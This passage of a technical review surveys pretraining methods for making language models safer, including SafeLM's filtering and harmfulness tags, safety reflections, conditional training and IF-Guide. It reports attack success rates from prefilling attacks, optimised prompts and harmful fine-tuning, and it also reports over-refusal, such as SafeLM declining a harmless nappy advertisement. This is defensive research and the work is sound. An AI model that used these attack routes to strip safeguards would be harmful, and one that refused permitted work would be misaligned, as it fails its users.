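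For pages that scored 4 or 5, a model instead wrote a dialogue in which one person makes a harmful request and the other politely declines, explains why and, where possible, suggests an alternative. If the postcard page had praised the killers and called for more lynchings, for example, the request might have been for a caption celebrating the murders. The researchers often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as "student" and "teacher", so that the model being trained would see refusals in varied settings.

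Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then turned the dialogue into a "moral education" article. In this example, the article might explain why celebrating racist violence harms people, using headings and the third-person style of an educational website. The dialogue teaches the model how someone refuses, and the article gives the reason for refusing without including a request.

### Adding the pieces one at a time

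Maini and colleagues compared models pretrained on five mixtures of text to find out what each kind of text contributed. All the models had the same instruction tuning, which included refusals of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured its attack success rate (ASR) on harmful requests from four test sets, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The last column shows the average score on nine tests of general ability.

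| Pretraining data | ASR after GSM8K | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | not reported |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% or 23.0% | 42.9% |

The paper gives two results for the full mixture, 20.0% in the text and 23.0% in the chart. The chart is probably right, because the main results also give 23.0% for the complete model. With either figure, moral education lowered the ASR by at most 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals and 10.2 for the rewritten text, which contradicts Maini and colleagues' claim that moral education brought "the largest gain".

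The order of the steps also affects these gains. The researchers made the moral-education articles from the refusal dialogues, so a model that has already seen the dialogues may have less to learn from the articles. Adding the articles first might have made them look more useful. No model was trained on raw text plus refusals, so it is unclear how much the rewriting matters once a model has seen refusals.

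### Why did removal alone do worse?

Surprisingly, keeping only the safest text raised the attack success rate (ASR) by five points. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns can't learn how to respond to them. This fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that toxicity filtering makes models worse at recognising toxicity.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The filter removed everything that scored 1 or more, including brief mentions of politics and amateur medical advice. It would also have removed news reports about violence and arguments against it. The model may have lost examples of people condemning harm, rather than examples of harm. It may also have had less text to learn from, or seen the same pages more often.

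The safe-only model had also seen some harmful requests, because its instruction tuning included them along with refusals. The researchers report no repeat training runs, so some of the five-point difference could also be chance. Two more models would help separate these explanations, one trained on raw text with the same number of documents removed at random, and the other on text with only the documents scored 4 or 5 removed.

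The same doubt applies to the rewritten text, which both changed how the corpus presents harmful subjects and added around 100 billion tokens in the careful style of a safety-trained model. Rewriting harmless pages in the same twelve formats would show whether the style alone improves safety.

A test in a fictional medical world gave the opposite ranking. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues pretrained models with 135 million parameters on invented facts about which drugs cause which outcomes. They treated a statement as harmful only if it started from a dangerous outcome and named a drug that would produce it. A warning about a drug's side effects counted as safe, though it contained the same fact.

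| Treatment of harmful statements | ASR, prefilling attack | ASR after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Remove them | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite them with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |

Rewriting did worse than removal on both tests, probably because the rewritten statement still names the drug. After removal, the model had to work out the answer by reversing what it had learned about side effects. Also removing the text about side effects brought both rates close to zero but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

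The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Many requests in the SafeLM tests, such as one for a defamatory article, need little specialised knowledge, so the outcome depends mainly on whether the model is willing to help. In the fictional world, a harmful answer depends on one particular fact, and rewriting preserves facts by design. Li and colleagues' template was also much cruder than SafeLM's varied prompts. Still, their result is a good reason to filter out documents about weapons or poisons, rather than rewrite them, when the facts themselves are dangerous.

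### Before and after safety post-training

Maini and colleagues also tested their base models by turning harmful requests into unfinished passages and judging the models' continuations. The table shows results with ordinary decoding.

| Stage | Standard model | SafeLM |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| After safety post-training | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| After fine-tuning on GSM8K | 38.8% | 23.0% |

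In the paper's text, the attack success rate (ASR) for base models is 44% for the standard model and 11% for SafeLM. The 11% and the 8.4% in the paper's headline result both depend on SafeBeam, which uses a harmfulness tag to choose safer continuations. Without SafeBeam, SafeLM's ASR is still about a third lower than the standard model's.

After safety post-training, both models had an attack success rate (ASR) near zero. Fine-tuning on GSM8K then raised the standard model's ASR from 1.6% to 38.8%, about a 24-fold increase, although Maini and colleagues write that it nearly quadrupled. They may have taken that figure from a comparison between models, since the standard base model's ASR was 3.8 times that of SafeLM with SafeBeam.

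They also call the increase in the safety-pretrained models "marginal", but it was substantial. With ordinary decoding, SafeLM went from answering fewer than one in a hundred harmful requests to answering almost a quarter of them, a rise of 22.3 percentage points, compared with 37.2 for the standard model.

Comparing each fine-tuned model with its own base model gives a better idea of what safety pretraining changed:

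share of base-model ASR regained = ASR after fine-tuning ÷ ASR of the base model

The standard model regained 88% and SafeLM regained 80%. If SafeLM had also regained 88%, its ASR would have been about 25.3%. SafeLM's safer base model therefore accounts for about 13.5 points of the 15.8-point gap between the fine-tuned models, and better resistance to fine-tuning accounts for only 2.3. These estimates are rough because the base models continued passages while the tuned models answered requests.

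On this reading, SafeLM loses the effects of safety post-training almost as easily as the standard model does, but is less harmful afterwards. This is useful if, as Ji and colleagues argue, models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Maini and colleagues make the stronger claim that SafeLM remains "highly robust".

### General ability and over-refusal

Safety pretraining had almost no effect on average general ability, but the models were too small for several of the nine tests to be informative. Across all the mixtures, models scored between 27.1% and 28.8% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Scores on a five-option test of common sense ranged from 18.8% to 20.9%, no better than guessing. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 7.0% with raw text to 4.7% with the full mixture. That might be a real loss, but both scores are very low.

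The results also provide little support for the claim that rewriting preserves facts that removal would lose. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the model trained on raw text scored 35.2%, the safe-only model 34.6% and the model with rewritten text 33.0%. General trivia may include few questions on sensitive subjects, where rewriting should help most. A test on the history of lynching or the Holocaust would be more informative.

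The paper is inconsistent about over-refusal. Its introduction mentions "modest impacts on helpfulness", but the results section reports no apparent loss of helpfulness, and a caption describes SafeLM as more helpful than the standard model. The results section deserves more weight because it describes a test. The researchers gave the models 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, taken from the PHTest collection, and GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into helpful, unhelpful, partly refused and fully refused.

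That test is too small to rule out a modest effect. Two equally cautious models that each refuse about 20% of requests on average could easily differ by six points on a sample of 300 by chance. The introduction's warning may be right even though the test didn't confirm it. One set of requests also can't cover every subject that SafeLM learned to treat as sensitive, which include alcohol, religion and medical advice.

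Maini and colleagues changed their abstract between the arXiv version of April 2025 and the NeurIPS version later that year. In April, they claimed no loss of performance on "standard LLM safety benchmarks", which makes little sense as a statement about general ability. They corrected this to "general tasks" in the NeurIPS version. Both abstracts report the same fall in attack success rate, from 38.8% to 8.4%, and neither mentions over-refusal. The NeurIPS abstract also omits how much data the researchers filtered (600 billion tokens) and generated (100 billion).

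Preparing that data took a lot of computation for a model of SafeLM's size. As a rule of thumb, a language model needs about two operations per parameter to read or write a token, and about six to train on one. If Qwen2.5-7B scored all 600 billion tokens, it used about 8.4 × 10²¹ operations. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same text takes about 6.1 × 10²¹. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the same scoring would add only about 3% to the computation needed for training. The researchers also published their classifier and data sets, so other developers don't have to repeat all of this work.

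### How far the results carry

The comparison doesn't show that pretraining is the best time to teach refusals. SafeLM was trained on refusal dialogues and moral lessons during pretraining and then had the same safety post-training as the standard model, so it was trained on more safety examples in total. A fairer baseline would add the same dialogues and lessons to the standard model's post-training. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, Llama was safer after fine-tuning when its post-training had included many more safety examples, so the extra examples could explain part of SafeLM's advantage.

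Much of SafeLM's training text also came from models that already had safety post-training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which generated the moral-education articles, had been trained to refuse requests and to discuss sensitive subjects. SafeLM may have inherited some of that behaviour by imitation, along with Llama's mistakes and its judgements about what is sensitive. This doesn't make the method less useful, but SafeLM is partly a product of the post-hoc training it is supposed to improve on.

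The ASR figures depend on another model, the HarmBench classifier, which is instructed not to count an answer as a successful attack if it is vague, very short or merely discusses the harmful behaviour. These rules should stop an educational answer about extremism from counting as extremist, but they also mean that an answer that tries to comply with a harmful request can count as safe because the model is too weak to give a proper answer. A larger model that tried to comply equally often might have a higher ASR.

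All the ablations use one architecture at one size, and fine-tuning on GSM8K is the only test of how well safety lasts. GSM8K's mathematics problems are unlike the requests that most customers would train a chatbot to answer. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, different harmless data sets damaged safety by different amounts, so the ranking of the five mixtures might also change with another task.

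In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues ran harder tests on the published SafeLM and compared it with a model of the same size and architecture that they had pretrained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection already filtered for quality and safety. Both models refused nearly all direct harmful requests, but prefilling attacks and optimised prompts had high success rates against both. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the attack success rate exceeded 75% for both models, even though the fine-tuning data included a few of each model's original instruction examples.

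Li and colleagues tested SafeLM as a rival to their own method, and the two models differed in pretraining data and instruction tuning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rewriting. But O'Brien and colleagues also found little benefit against harmful fine-tuning when they tested a filtered model from the SafeLM project. The gains that Maini and colleagues measured after harmless fine-tuning therefore don't seem to hold when someone deliberately trains the model to be harmful.

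## Labelling harmful text during pretraining

Developers can also leave harmful text in the pretraining data and mark it as harmful. The model still learns from the text but also learns to associate it with the mark, which developers can use to steer the model as it generates text. SafeLM's main result, a fall in attack success rate (ASR) from 38.8% to 8.4%, depends on such a mark.

A small example shows what labels can and can't do. Suppose that 1,000 sentences in a corpus begin with "You are such a" and that 200 of them continue with an insult. A classifier labels each sentence good or bad and makes a few mistakes:

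| Label | Insults | Harmless sentences | Share that are insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 760 | 1.3% |
| Bad | 190 | 40 | 82.6% |
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |

If a model learns these proportions perfectly and the developer starts the sentence with the good label, the model writes an insult 1.3% of the time. If the developer leaves the label out, the model has to choose one itself. It chooses "good" 77% of the time and "bad" 23% of the time, and writes as many insults as a model trained without labels:

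0.77 × 1.3% + 0.23 × 82.6% = 20%

Labelling harmful text during pretraining makes a model less toxic only if the label is also used during generation. The classifier's mistakes limit how much toxicity can fall.

### Conditional training

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested this idea on models with 124 million parameters. They scored every sentence in 3.3 billion tokens of the Pile with the toxicity classifier Detoxify and put a special "good" or "bad" token in front of it. The model then learned to predict both the labels and the text:

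L = −Σ [ log P(cᵢ | earlier text) + log P(xᵢ | earlier text, cᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is the i-th sentence and cᵢ is its label. This is the ordinary pretraining loss on text that contains labels, so the method needs no change to the training software. The method is called conditional training because the model learns the probability of a sentence given its label. To generate text, the researchers started with the good token and blocked both tokens from the output.

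They compared conditional training with standard pretraining and four other ways of using the same scores:

| Objective | Treatment of toxic text |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Drops the documents with the worst average scores and repeats the rest |
| Conditional training | Keeps every sentence and labels it |
| Unlikelihood training | Makes the tokens of toxic sentences less probable |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives toxic sentences less weight |
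| Advantage-weighted regression | Weights each token by how far the sentence's score beats the model's own estimate |

The standard model's unprompted output had an average toxicity of 0.0141. Conditional training reduced this to 0.0011 and gave the best balance of low toxicity and general ability. The conditionally trained model was slightly better than the standard one at predicting the last word of a passage, although its output was a little less varied.

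Korbak and colleagues explain that conditional training lets a model learn from the whole corpus without imitating its worst parts. In the example above, a filter that dropped the 230 bad sentences would leave a model that also wrote insults 1.3% of the time but had learned nothing from those sentences. With reward-weighted regression, by contrast, the model kept learning to imitate toxic sentences, because at the setting used for toxicity, a sentence that was certainly toxic still had 37% of the weight of a harmless one.

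Unlikelihood training resisted hostile prompts better than conditional training, but it badly damaged the model's ability to predict text. When another language model searched for prompts that provoked toxicity, the worst prompt it found produced an average toxicity of 0.96 in the standard model, 0.16 in the conditional model and 0.008 in the model with unlikelihood training. The conditional model's toxicity was still rising after ten rounds of this search, so the good label offers limited protection against a hostile prompt.

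These models are small, and Detoxify both labelled the training text and scored the output, which probably makes all five methods look more effective than they are. The idea did spread to larger models. Korbak and colleagues cite the report on Google's PaLM 2, which describes good results on toxicity from adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data.

### Labels in plain English

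In the same month, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, described two methods that use ordinary words as labels. They divided their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective. The MEDA method starts a sample with metadata such as "toxicity: 0.1", and the INST method starts it with an instruction or description such as "This is a non-toxic post."

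They labelled 90% of the samples that scored 0.5 or more, which made up about 4% of the corpus. For INST, they also labelled 90% of the samples that scored below 0.1. About 65% of the corpus had no label, so the model also learned to write without one. This allows a test of how training with labels affects output when the prompt has no label. The table shows toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts.

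| Parameters | Standard data | Filtered data | INST, no instruction | INST, non-toxic instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 8.3 billion | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

INST cut toxicity probability by 60% to 70% when the non-toxic instruction was placed before the prompt. Without the instruction, the reduction was 5% to 14%, and filtering worked better. This is close to what the simple example predicts. The small reduction may come from the mix of unlabelled text, which contained few of the most toxic samples but also few of the cleanest.

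Prabhumoye and colleagues didn't run the important control of putting the same instruction in front of the standard model's prompts, so some of the improvement may come from the instruction's wording rather than from pretraining. In the 4chan experiments, Li and colleagues found that a prompt asking for respectful output lowered toxicity considerably in some tests and hardly at all in others.

Using fewer labels also made the method less effective. In the smallest model, labelling 11% of the low-scoring samples instead of 90% raised toxicity probability under the instruction from 0.14 to 0.25. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it rose only to 0.18, so larger models may need fewer labels. Exact toxicity scores worked much less well than MEDA's two fixed values, perhaps because each score appeared too rarely for the model to learn what it meant.

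Replacing toxic samples with non-toxic ones did not make models worse at detecting offensive text, although Prabhumoye and colleagues had expected filtering to do so. At 8.3 billion parameters, the filtered model scored 61.0 on detection, the INST model 61.7 and the standard model 54.7 (50 is chance). Removing toxic documents without replacing them made detection 8% worse. The case for labels therefore depends more on the control they give during generation, and less on preserving knowledge of toxicity, than the researchers suggest.

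Prabhumoye and colleagues warn that this control could also be misused, because the toxic label would make the model write toxic text. Anyone could use that label in an open-weight model.

### SafeLM's harmfulness tag

Maini and colleagues marked harmful text with a single special token, the harmfulness tag. They inserted it only in segments that their classifiers judged unsafe, at random positions amounting to 5% of the segment's length, so a 2,000-token segment received about 100 tags. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate. During instruction tuning, they added some tagged examples so that the model would keep associating the tag with harmful text.

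Because the positions are random, the model can't predict exactly where a tag will appear. In text that is clearly unsafe, its best estimate is about 5% at every position, and in safe text it is zero:

P(tag comes next) ≈ 0.05 × P(text is unsafe)

A tag probability of 4% would therefore mean that the model assigns about an 80% probability to the text being unsafe. The tag works as a built-in harm detector even if the model never outputs it.

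Placing the tags at random may also weaken the detector over a long answer. Only about 5% of 60-token stretches of tagged harmful text would contain no tag, so a long stretch without one suggests that the text is safe. A perfectly trained model would therefore assign a lower probability of harm to its own untagged answer as the answer grew longer. Whether a real model does this is unknown.

### One step of SafeBeam

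SafeBeam is a decoding method that uses these tag probabilities. At each step it takes the most likely next tokens, adds each one to the text, and checks how likely the tag is to come next. It drops the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

Suppose the model has written "When he finally arrived, she called him a" and SafeBeam will keep one continuation. The numbers are invented:

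| Candidate | Probability | Probability of the tag next | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| liar | 40% | 1.2% | Dropped |
| idiot | 30% | 3.5% | Dropped |
| taxi | 20% | 0.1% | Chosen |
| hero | 10% | 0.2% | Less probable than "taxi" |

A model that always takes the most probable word would have written "liar". SafeBeam drops both "idiot" and "liar", although "liar" might be a fair description of the man. It then chooses "taxi" because that is more probable than "hero".

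SafeBeam always drops half the candidates, however harmful or harmless they are. Even if all four were harmful, it would keep two. It can make an answer less harmful, but it has no threshold at which it stops the answer, so a refusal has to come from the model itself.

The method also takes more computation, since the model in this example evaluates four extended texts instead of one to write one token. In general, with k continuations and N candidates for each, SafeBeam needs about k × N evaluations per step, compared with k for ordinary beam search. A server can run these evaluations in parallel, so the delay may increase less than the computation does.

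### What the 8.4% includes

The 8.4% result depends on both the tag and SafeBeam. With ordinary decoding, SafeLM's ASR was 23.0%, so SafeBeam accounts for 14.6 points of the 30.4-point improvement, or nearly half. The abstract mentions the tag but not that the 8.4% depends on a different way of generating text.

The tag seems to have little effect unless SafeBeam is used. In the ablation of SafeLM's training data, the model trained on the full mixture without the tag had an attack success rate no higher than the complete model's under ordinary decoding. *Beyond Safe Data* likewise describes SafeLM's tagging as much less effective without SafeBeam.

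Maini and colleagues also tested whether the tag has to be present in pretraining. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the attack success rate was about 8% for the model with the tag in pretraining and about 30% for the model where the tag was first introduced in instruction tuning. They conclude that adding the tag during fine-tuning is too brittle.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of timing. The model with the late tag had standard pretraining, whereas the other apparently also had SafeLM's rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. Comparing each model with a similar one that doesn't use the tag is fairer. The late tag lowered the standard model's ASR by roughly a quarter, from 38.8% to about 30%. The early tag with SafeBeam lowered SafeLM's ASR by nearly two-thirds, from 23.0% to 8.4%. It is unclear from the paper whether both tagged models used SafeBeam. If they did, the early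 tag still worked better, but timing accounts for less than the full gap between 8% and 30%.

### Safety reflections

A model with SafeLM's tag needs a special decoding method because it never has to state whether its text is harmful. Safety Reflection Pretraining, which Li and colleagues introduced in June 2026, trains the model to write that judgement itself. The method has four steps:

1. Split each pretraining document into segments of up to 100 words, ending at a sentence boundary where possible.
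2. Have a guard classifier, the smallest Qwen3Guard model, judge each segment.
3. Insert the verdict after the segment, between two special markers. The verdict is either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. After an unsafe verdict, add the token that ends a text.
4. Add verdicts to the example answers used in post-training. The first one judges the user's request, and the others judge the answer segment by segment.

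When the trained model answers a question, it labels the safety of the text it has just written at regular intervals. If it writes "Unsafe", it has learned to produce the end-of-text token next, so generation stops. This works with ordinary decoding. Each label refers to the segment before it, whereas SafeLM's tags are placed at random and can appear before the harmful words they are meant to mark.

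### An invented medical world

Li and colleagues also tested reflections in MedSafetyWorld, their fictional medical world of 10,000 compounds and 1,500 health outcomes. Because its rule for what counts as harmful is artificial, they could remove every harmful statement without classifier errors, which is impossible with real web pages.

Removal had worked better than rewriting in this world, and adding reflections lowered the ASR much further:

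| Treatment of harmful statements | ASR, prefilling attack | ASR after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Remove them | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite them with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Remove them and add reflections | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The stricter filter, which also removed warnings about side effects, brought both rates close to zero, but the resulting model answered only 53.9% of safe questions correctly. The model with reflections seldom gave harmful answers and still answered 75.0% of safe questions correctly, so it kept the useful knowledge.

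Results in MedSafetyWorld are weak evidence of how well reflections would work elsewhere. A simple rule separates harmful statements from safe ones there, and a model can learn it from many examples in the same few formats. Real requests are much harder to judge. The same people also designed both MedSafetyWorld and the method that did best in it.

The researchers also tried longer causal chains, in which two compounds each change something in the body and the changes together produce an outcome. With these chains, the stronger of two prefilling attacks succeeded 16.8% of the time against the model trained on reflections in both pretraining and post-training, and 64.2% of the time against the model trained on them only in post-training.

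### Results on real text

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained versions of their 1.7-billion-parameter web-text model with reflections in pretraining, post-training, both or neither. They compared these versions with the published SafeLM. A judge model classified an answer as a successful attack if it showed any tendency to comply.

| Model | Prefilling attack | Optimised prompts, DirectHarm4 | Optimised prompts, AdvBench |
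|---|---|---|---|
| No reflections | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| SafeLM | 60.9% | 24.9% | 23.6% |
| Reflections in pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Reflections in post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Reflections in both | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

The model trained with reflections in both stages had by far the best results, and this approach also gave the lowest ASR at 135 million, 360 million and 4 billion parameters. With ordinary decoding, SafeLM did only slightly better than the model without reflections on two of the tests and slightly worse on the third. With SafeBeam, its ASR after fine-tuning on harmful examples still exceeded 60%.

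SafeLM was pretrained on about six times as much text as the model with reflections in both stages, which is probably why it scored higher on general knowledge (51.7 against 46.8). A judge also preferred SafeLM's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 38% of the time, against 22% for the model with reflections. But SafeLM refused more harmless requests. For example, it refused to write an advertisement for nappies because the product was for children.

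### A changed tendency or a built-in filter?

These methods could make a model safer by changing what it tends to write, or by teaching it to recognise harmful text without changing what it tends to write. The results mostly support the second explanation.

The clearest evidence comes from the model that had reflections only in pretraining. It was trained on 100 billion tokens with verdicts throughout, but after ordinary post-training it was no safer than the model trained without verdicts, and it was much worse on AdvBench. If the verdicts had made the model less likely to write harmful text, some of that benefit should have survived post-training. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference in format between pretraining and post-training. This explanation is plausible, and it also means that the protection depends on the model continuing to write verdicts.

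Even before post-training, the base model uses what it has learned. When it had to complete harmful passages, reflections lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 9.9% to 2.9%. But the score would be the same whether the model had no tendency to write a harmful sentence or wrote one, judged it unsafe and stopped.

Conditional training and INST change the model's tendency only while a good label is present, so they fit neither description exactly. With the label, the model produces different words from the start and doesn't have to stop itself. Removing INST's instruction brings back most of the toxicity. These methods let a developer switch the change on or off, while SafeBeam and safety reflections are closer to filters that share the model's parameters.

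Adding reflections in post-training accounts for 82% to 89% of the total reduction in ASR on the three tests. Adding them in pretraining as well makes the filter more accurate. In a safety classification test, the model with reflections in both stages caught 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% for the model with them only in post-training. The model with both was also less likely to stop writing verdicts under attack.

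More post-training might achieve some of the same improvement. Li and colleagues used only half of their post-training data, so that a long post-training stage would not hide the effects of pretraining. This is reasonable for an experiment about pretraining, but a company could use all the data. The advantage in classification was also smaller for larger models, because they learned more from the post-training examples. The researchers suggest adding verdicts only to a later part of the pretraining text, which would be cheaper.

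### The cost of stopping to check

Reflections probably add little computation to text generation, although Li and colleagues don't report a measurement. If a 100-word segment contains about 130 tokens and a safe verdict takes five, the model writes about 4% more tokens. A separate 0.6-billion-parameter guard would add about 35% to the computation of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but less than 1% to that of a 70-billion-parameter model. For large models, reflections might well require more computation than a small guard.

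Labelling the corpus takes more computation, but developers do it only once. It took about 12% as much computation as training the 1.7-billion-parameter model, by the same rule of thumb as for SafeLM's data. This estimate excludes the instructions that the guard processes with each segment.

Checking less often would save computation but seems to make the model less safe. In a test with 360-million-parameter models, prefilling attacks succeeded 21% of the time with segments of up to 100 words and 39% with segments of up to 300. The rate didn't rise steadily with length, as it was 33% with segments of 1,000 words. Longer segments also let the model write more harmful text before the first check. Even with short segments, a user could see almost 100 words before the model stops, unless the operator holds back each segment until it has been checked.

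### False stops

A model that checks itself many times has many chances to stop by mistake. If f is the chance of a false alarm on a harmless segment, n is the number of segments and the errors are independent, then:

P(harmless answer is cut off) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a false-alarm rate of 1% per segment, a harmless answer of five segments would have a 4.9% chance of ending early, and one of 20 segments an 18% chance. Errors within one answer are probably related, which would lower these figures, but longer answers would still be more likely to end early.

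False stops seem to be rare on ordinary requests. A judge rated 96.0% of the answers from the model with reflections to 300 harmless requests as helpful, compared with 93.7% for the model without reflections and 88.7% for SafeLM. False stops could therefore have made at most 12 of the 300 answers unhelpful. The model with reflections also followed detailed instructions about as well as the one without them.

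False alarms are more likely on requests that merely sound dangerous. In the safety classification test, adding reflections to pretraining lowered precision from 97.8% to 94.9%. If half the answers in that test were unsafe, the false-alarm rate would have risen from about 1.8% to 4.9%. The guard that wrote the verdicts also wrongly flagged 24% of the safe answers in XSTest, a test set for over-refusal, and a model trained on its judgements may have learned some of the same mistakes. To find out, researchers would need to measure how often the model cuts off its own answers, including long ones, to requests that only sound dangerous.

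### Who controls the filter

Li and colleagues designed their method for companies that keep control of their models, even when customers fine-tune them. As safeguards in their tests, the company mixed about 30 of its own post-training examples into the customer's data and started every answer with the marker that opens a verdict, so that the model would begin by judging the request.

| Fine-tuning data | ASR with both safeguards | ASR without them |
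|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0% | 20.75% |
| Harmful examples | 7.0% | 79.5% |

With the safeguards, reflections protected the model very well. Without them, the model stopped writing verdicts, and fine-tuning on harmful examples made it about as unsafe as the models without reflections. Including a short hint about the next segment in each verdict cut the success rate of prefilling attacks to 0.3%, but fine-tuning on school mathematics without the safeguards still raised the attack success rate to 33.5%.

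An open-weight model with reflections still has an advantage over one that relies on a separate guard, because its filter comes with the parameters and protects people who run the model as published. The filter does little to stop someone from fine-tuning the model to be harmful, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken it by accident.

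## Penalising harmful text in the training loss

A model pretrained on labelled harmful text still learns to write that text. Developers can instead train the model to give harmful text a low probability, which goes further than leaving it out of the training data. IF-Guide penalises tokens that seem to cause toxic output, and DETER penalises documents about medicine, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Both methods suppressed their targets more strongly than filtering did. However, the models were small, and nobody has shown that a penalty during pretraining makes a reduction in toxicity last.

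### Leaving text out and training against it

The ordinary pretraining loss treats every token alike. The penalised loss reverses the sign at the positions T that hold harmful tokens:

Ordinary loss: L = −Σ log P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Penalised loss: L = −Σ[t not in T] log P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) + λ · Σ[t in T] log P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty. Setting λ to 0 gives the loss masking that Rathi and Radford used. When λ is above 0, training makes the harmful tokens less likely.

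A model trained on filtered text can still form insults from words it learned in harmless sentences. Penalising harmful text in the loss trains the model directly against those combinations, which filtering alone does not do.

Penalties also differ in how hard they push. If a harmful token has probability p, one training step changes its logit in proportion to these amounts:

| Treatment of the harmful token | Term in the loss | Push at p = 0.1 | Push at p = 0.001 |
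|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −log p | +0.9 | +0.999 |
| Masking | none | 0 | 0 |
| Unlikelihood training | −log(1 − p) | −0.1 | −0.001 |
| Penalty with λ = 1 | log p | −0.9 | −0.999 |

Unlikelihood training, which Korbak and colleagues tested, pushes a token's probability p down less strongly as p approaches zero. The penalty with log p keeps pushing even on tokens that the model would almost never write, because its term can fall without limit. Only the training on other text restrains it.

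Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, compared masking and unlikelihood training at the end of pretraining for OLMo 1B, a model whose earlier data contained little toxic text. They replaced about 5% of the final four billion tokens with Reddit posts that had failed a toxicity filter. With either method, the model's output was less toxic than after ordinary training on the same posts, and a linear probe distinguished toxic comments from harmless ones more accurately. Training only on the harmless sentences in those posts did not improve the probe's accuracy.

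The unlikelihood penalty led to higher perplexity on harmless Reddit text than masking did (17.9 against 17.1), possibly because the model had learned to avoid the style of Reddit along with the insults. Wang and colleagues also had to limit the penalty to sentences that the classifier scored above 0.99, since penalising less certain ones made the model slightly worse. A classifier's false positives therefore do more damage here than in a filter, because the penalty trains the model to avoid harmless text instead of just removing it from the training data.

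### What an influence function estimates

Toxicity classifiers find text that looks toxic. An influence function estimates how much a training example changes the probability of a particular output, whatever the example looks like. The direct way to measure this would be to retrain the model with slightly more weight on that example, which is impossible to do for every document in a corpus. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, start from a standard approximation:

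I(x, q) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x; θ), with f(θ) = log P(c | a; θ)

- x is the training example, and q is a query made up of a prompt a and a completion c.
- θ stands for the model's parameters.
- ∇f(θ) is the change in the parameters that would make the completion more likely.
- ∇L(x; θ) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
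- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how strongly the rest of the data resists a change in the parameters.

In a model with a single parameter, if ∇f is 2, ∇L is −3 and H is 4, the influence is −(2 × −3) / 4 = 1.5. Giving the example an extra weight of 0.01 would raise the log-probability of the completion by about 0.015, making it about 1.5% more likely. If H were 40, the other data would resist changes to the parameter ten times as strongly, and the effect would be a tenth as large.

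The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has a billion rows and a billion columns, so it is too large to invert directly. Coalson and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the model's layers as independent.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models. To test influence functions in practice, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contained a given grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact. High toxicity scores are therefore decent evidence about a large group of tokens but weak evidence about any single token.

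### How IF-Guide selects and suppresses tokens

Coalson and colleagues first tried removing the documents with the most influence on toxic completions and retraining Pythia-160M, a small open model. Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by a third but raised perplexity by 21%. High-scoring documents often contained mostly common words and punctuation, which occur in toxic and harmless text alike. IF-Guide deals with this in five steps:

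1. Take toxic and harmless completions from RealToxicityPrompts and average the gradients in each group. Subtracting one average from the other cancels much of what the groups have in common.
2. Use the difference to score every token in the training data: S = −(g_toxic − g_harmless)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(token).
3. Mark the tokens in the top 1% of scores, and rank documents by how many marked tokens they contain and how high those tokens score. A lone high-scoring token in an otherwise ordinary document then counts for little.
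4. Go down the ranking and select each marked token with one neighbour on either side, until the selection reaches 2% of the corpus.
5. Pretrain a new model from scratch with the penalised loss and λ = 1.

The paper's version of the scoring formula omits the minus sign. As written, it would select the tokens that make toxic output less likely, so the omission is presumably a mistake.

A test on Pythia-410M separates the benefit of finding these tokens from the benefit of penalising them.

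| Treatment | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.575 | 20.80 |
| Remove documents that Detoxify flags | 0.334 | 20.60 |
| Ignore the selected tokens (λ = 0) | 0.26 | 20.78 |
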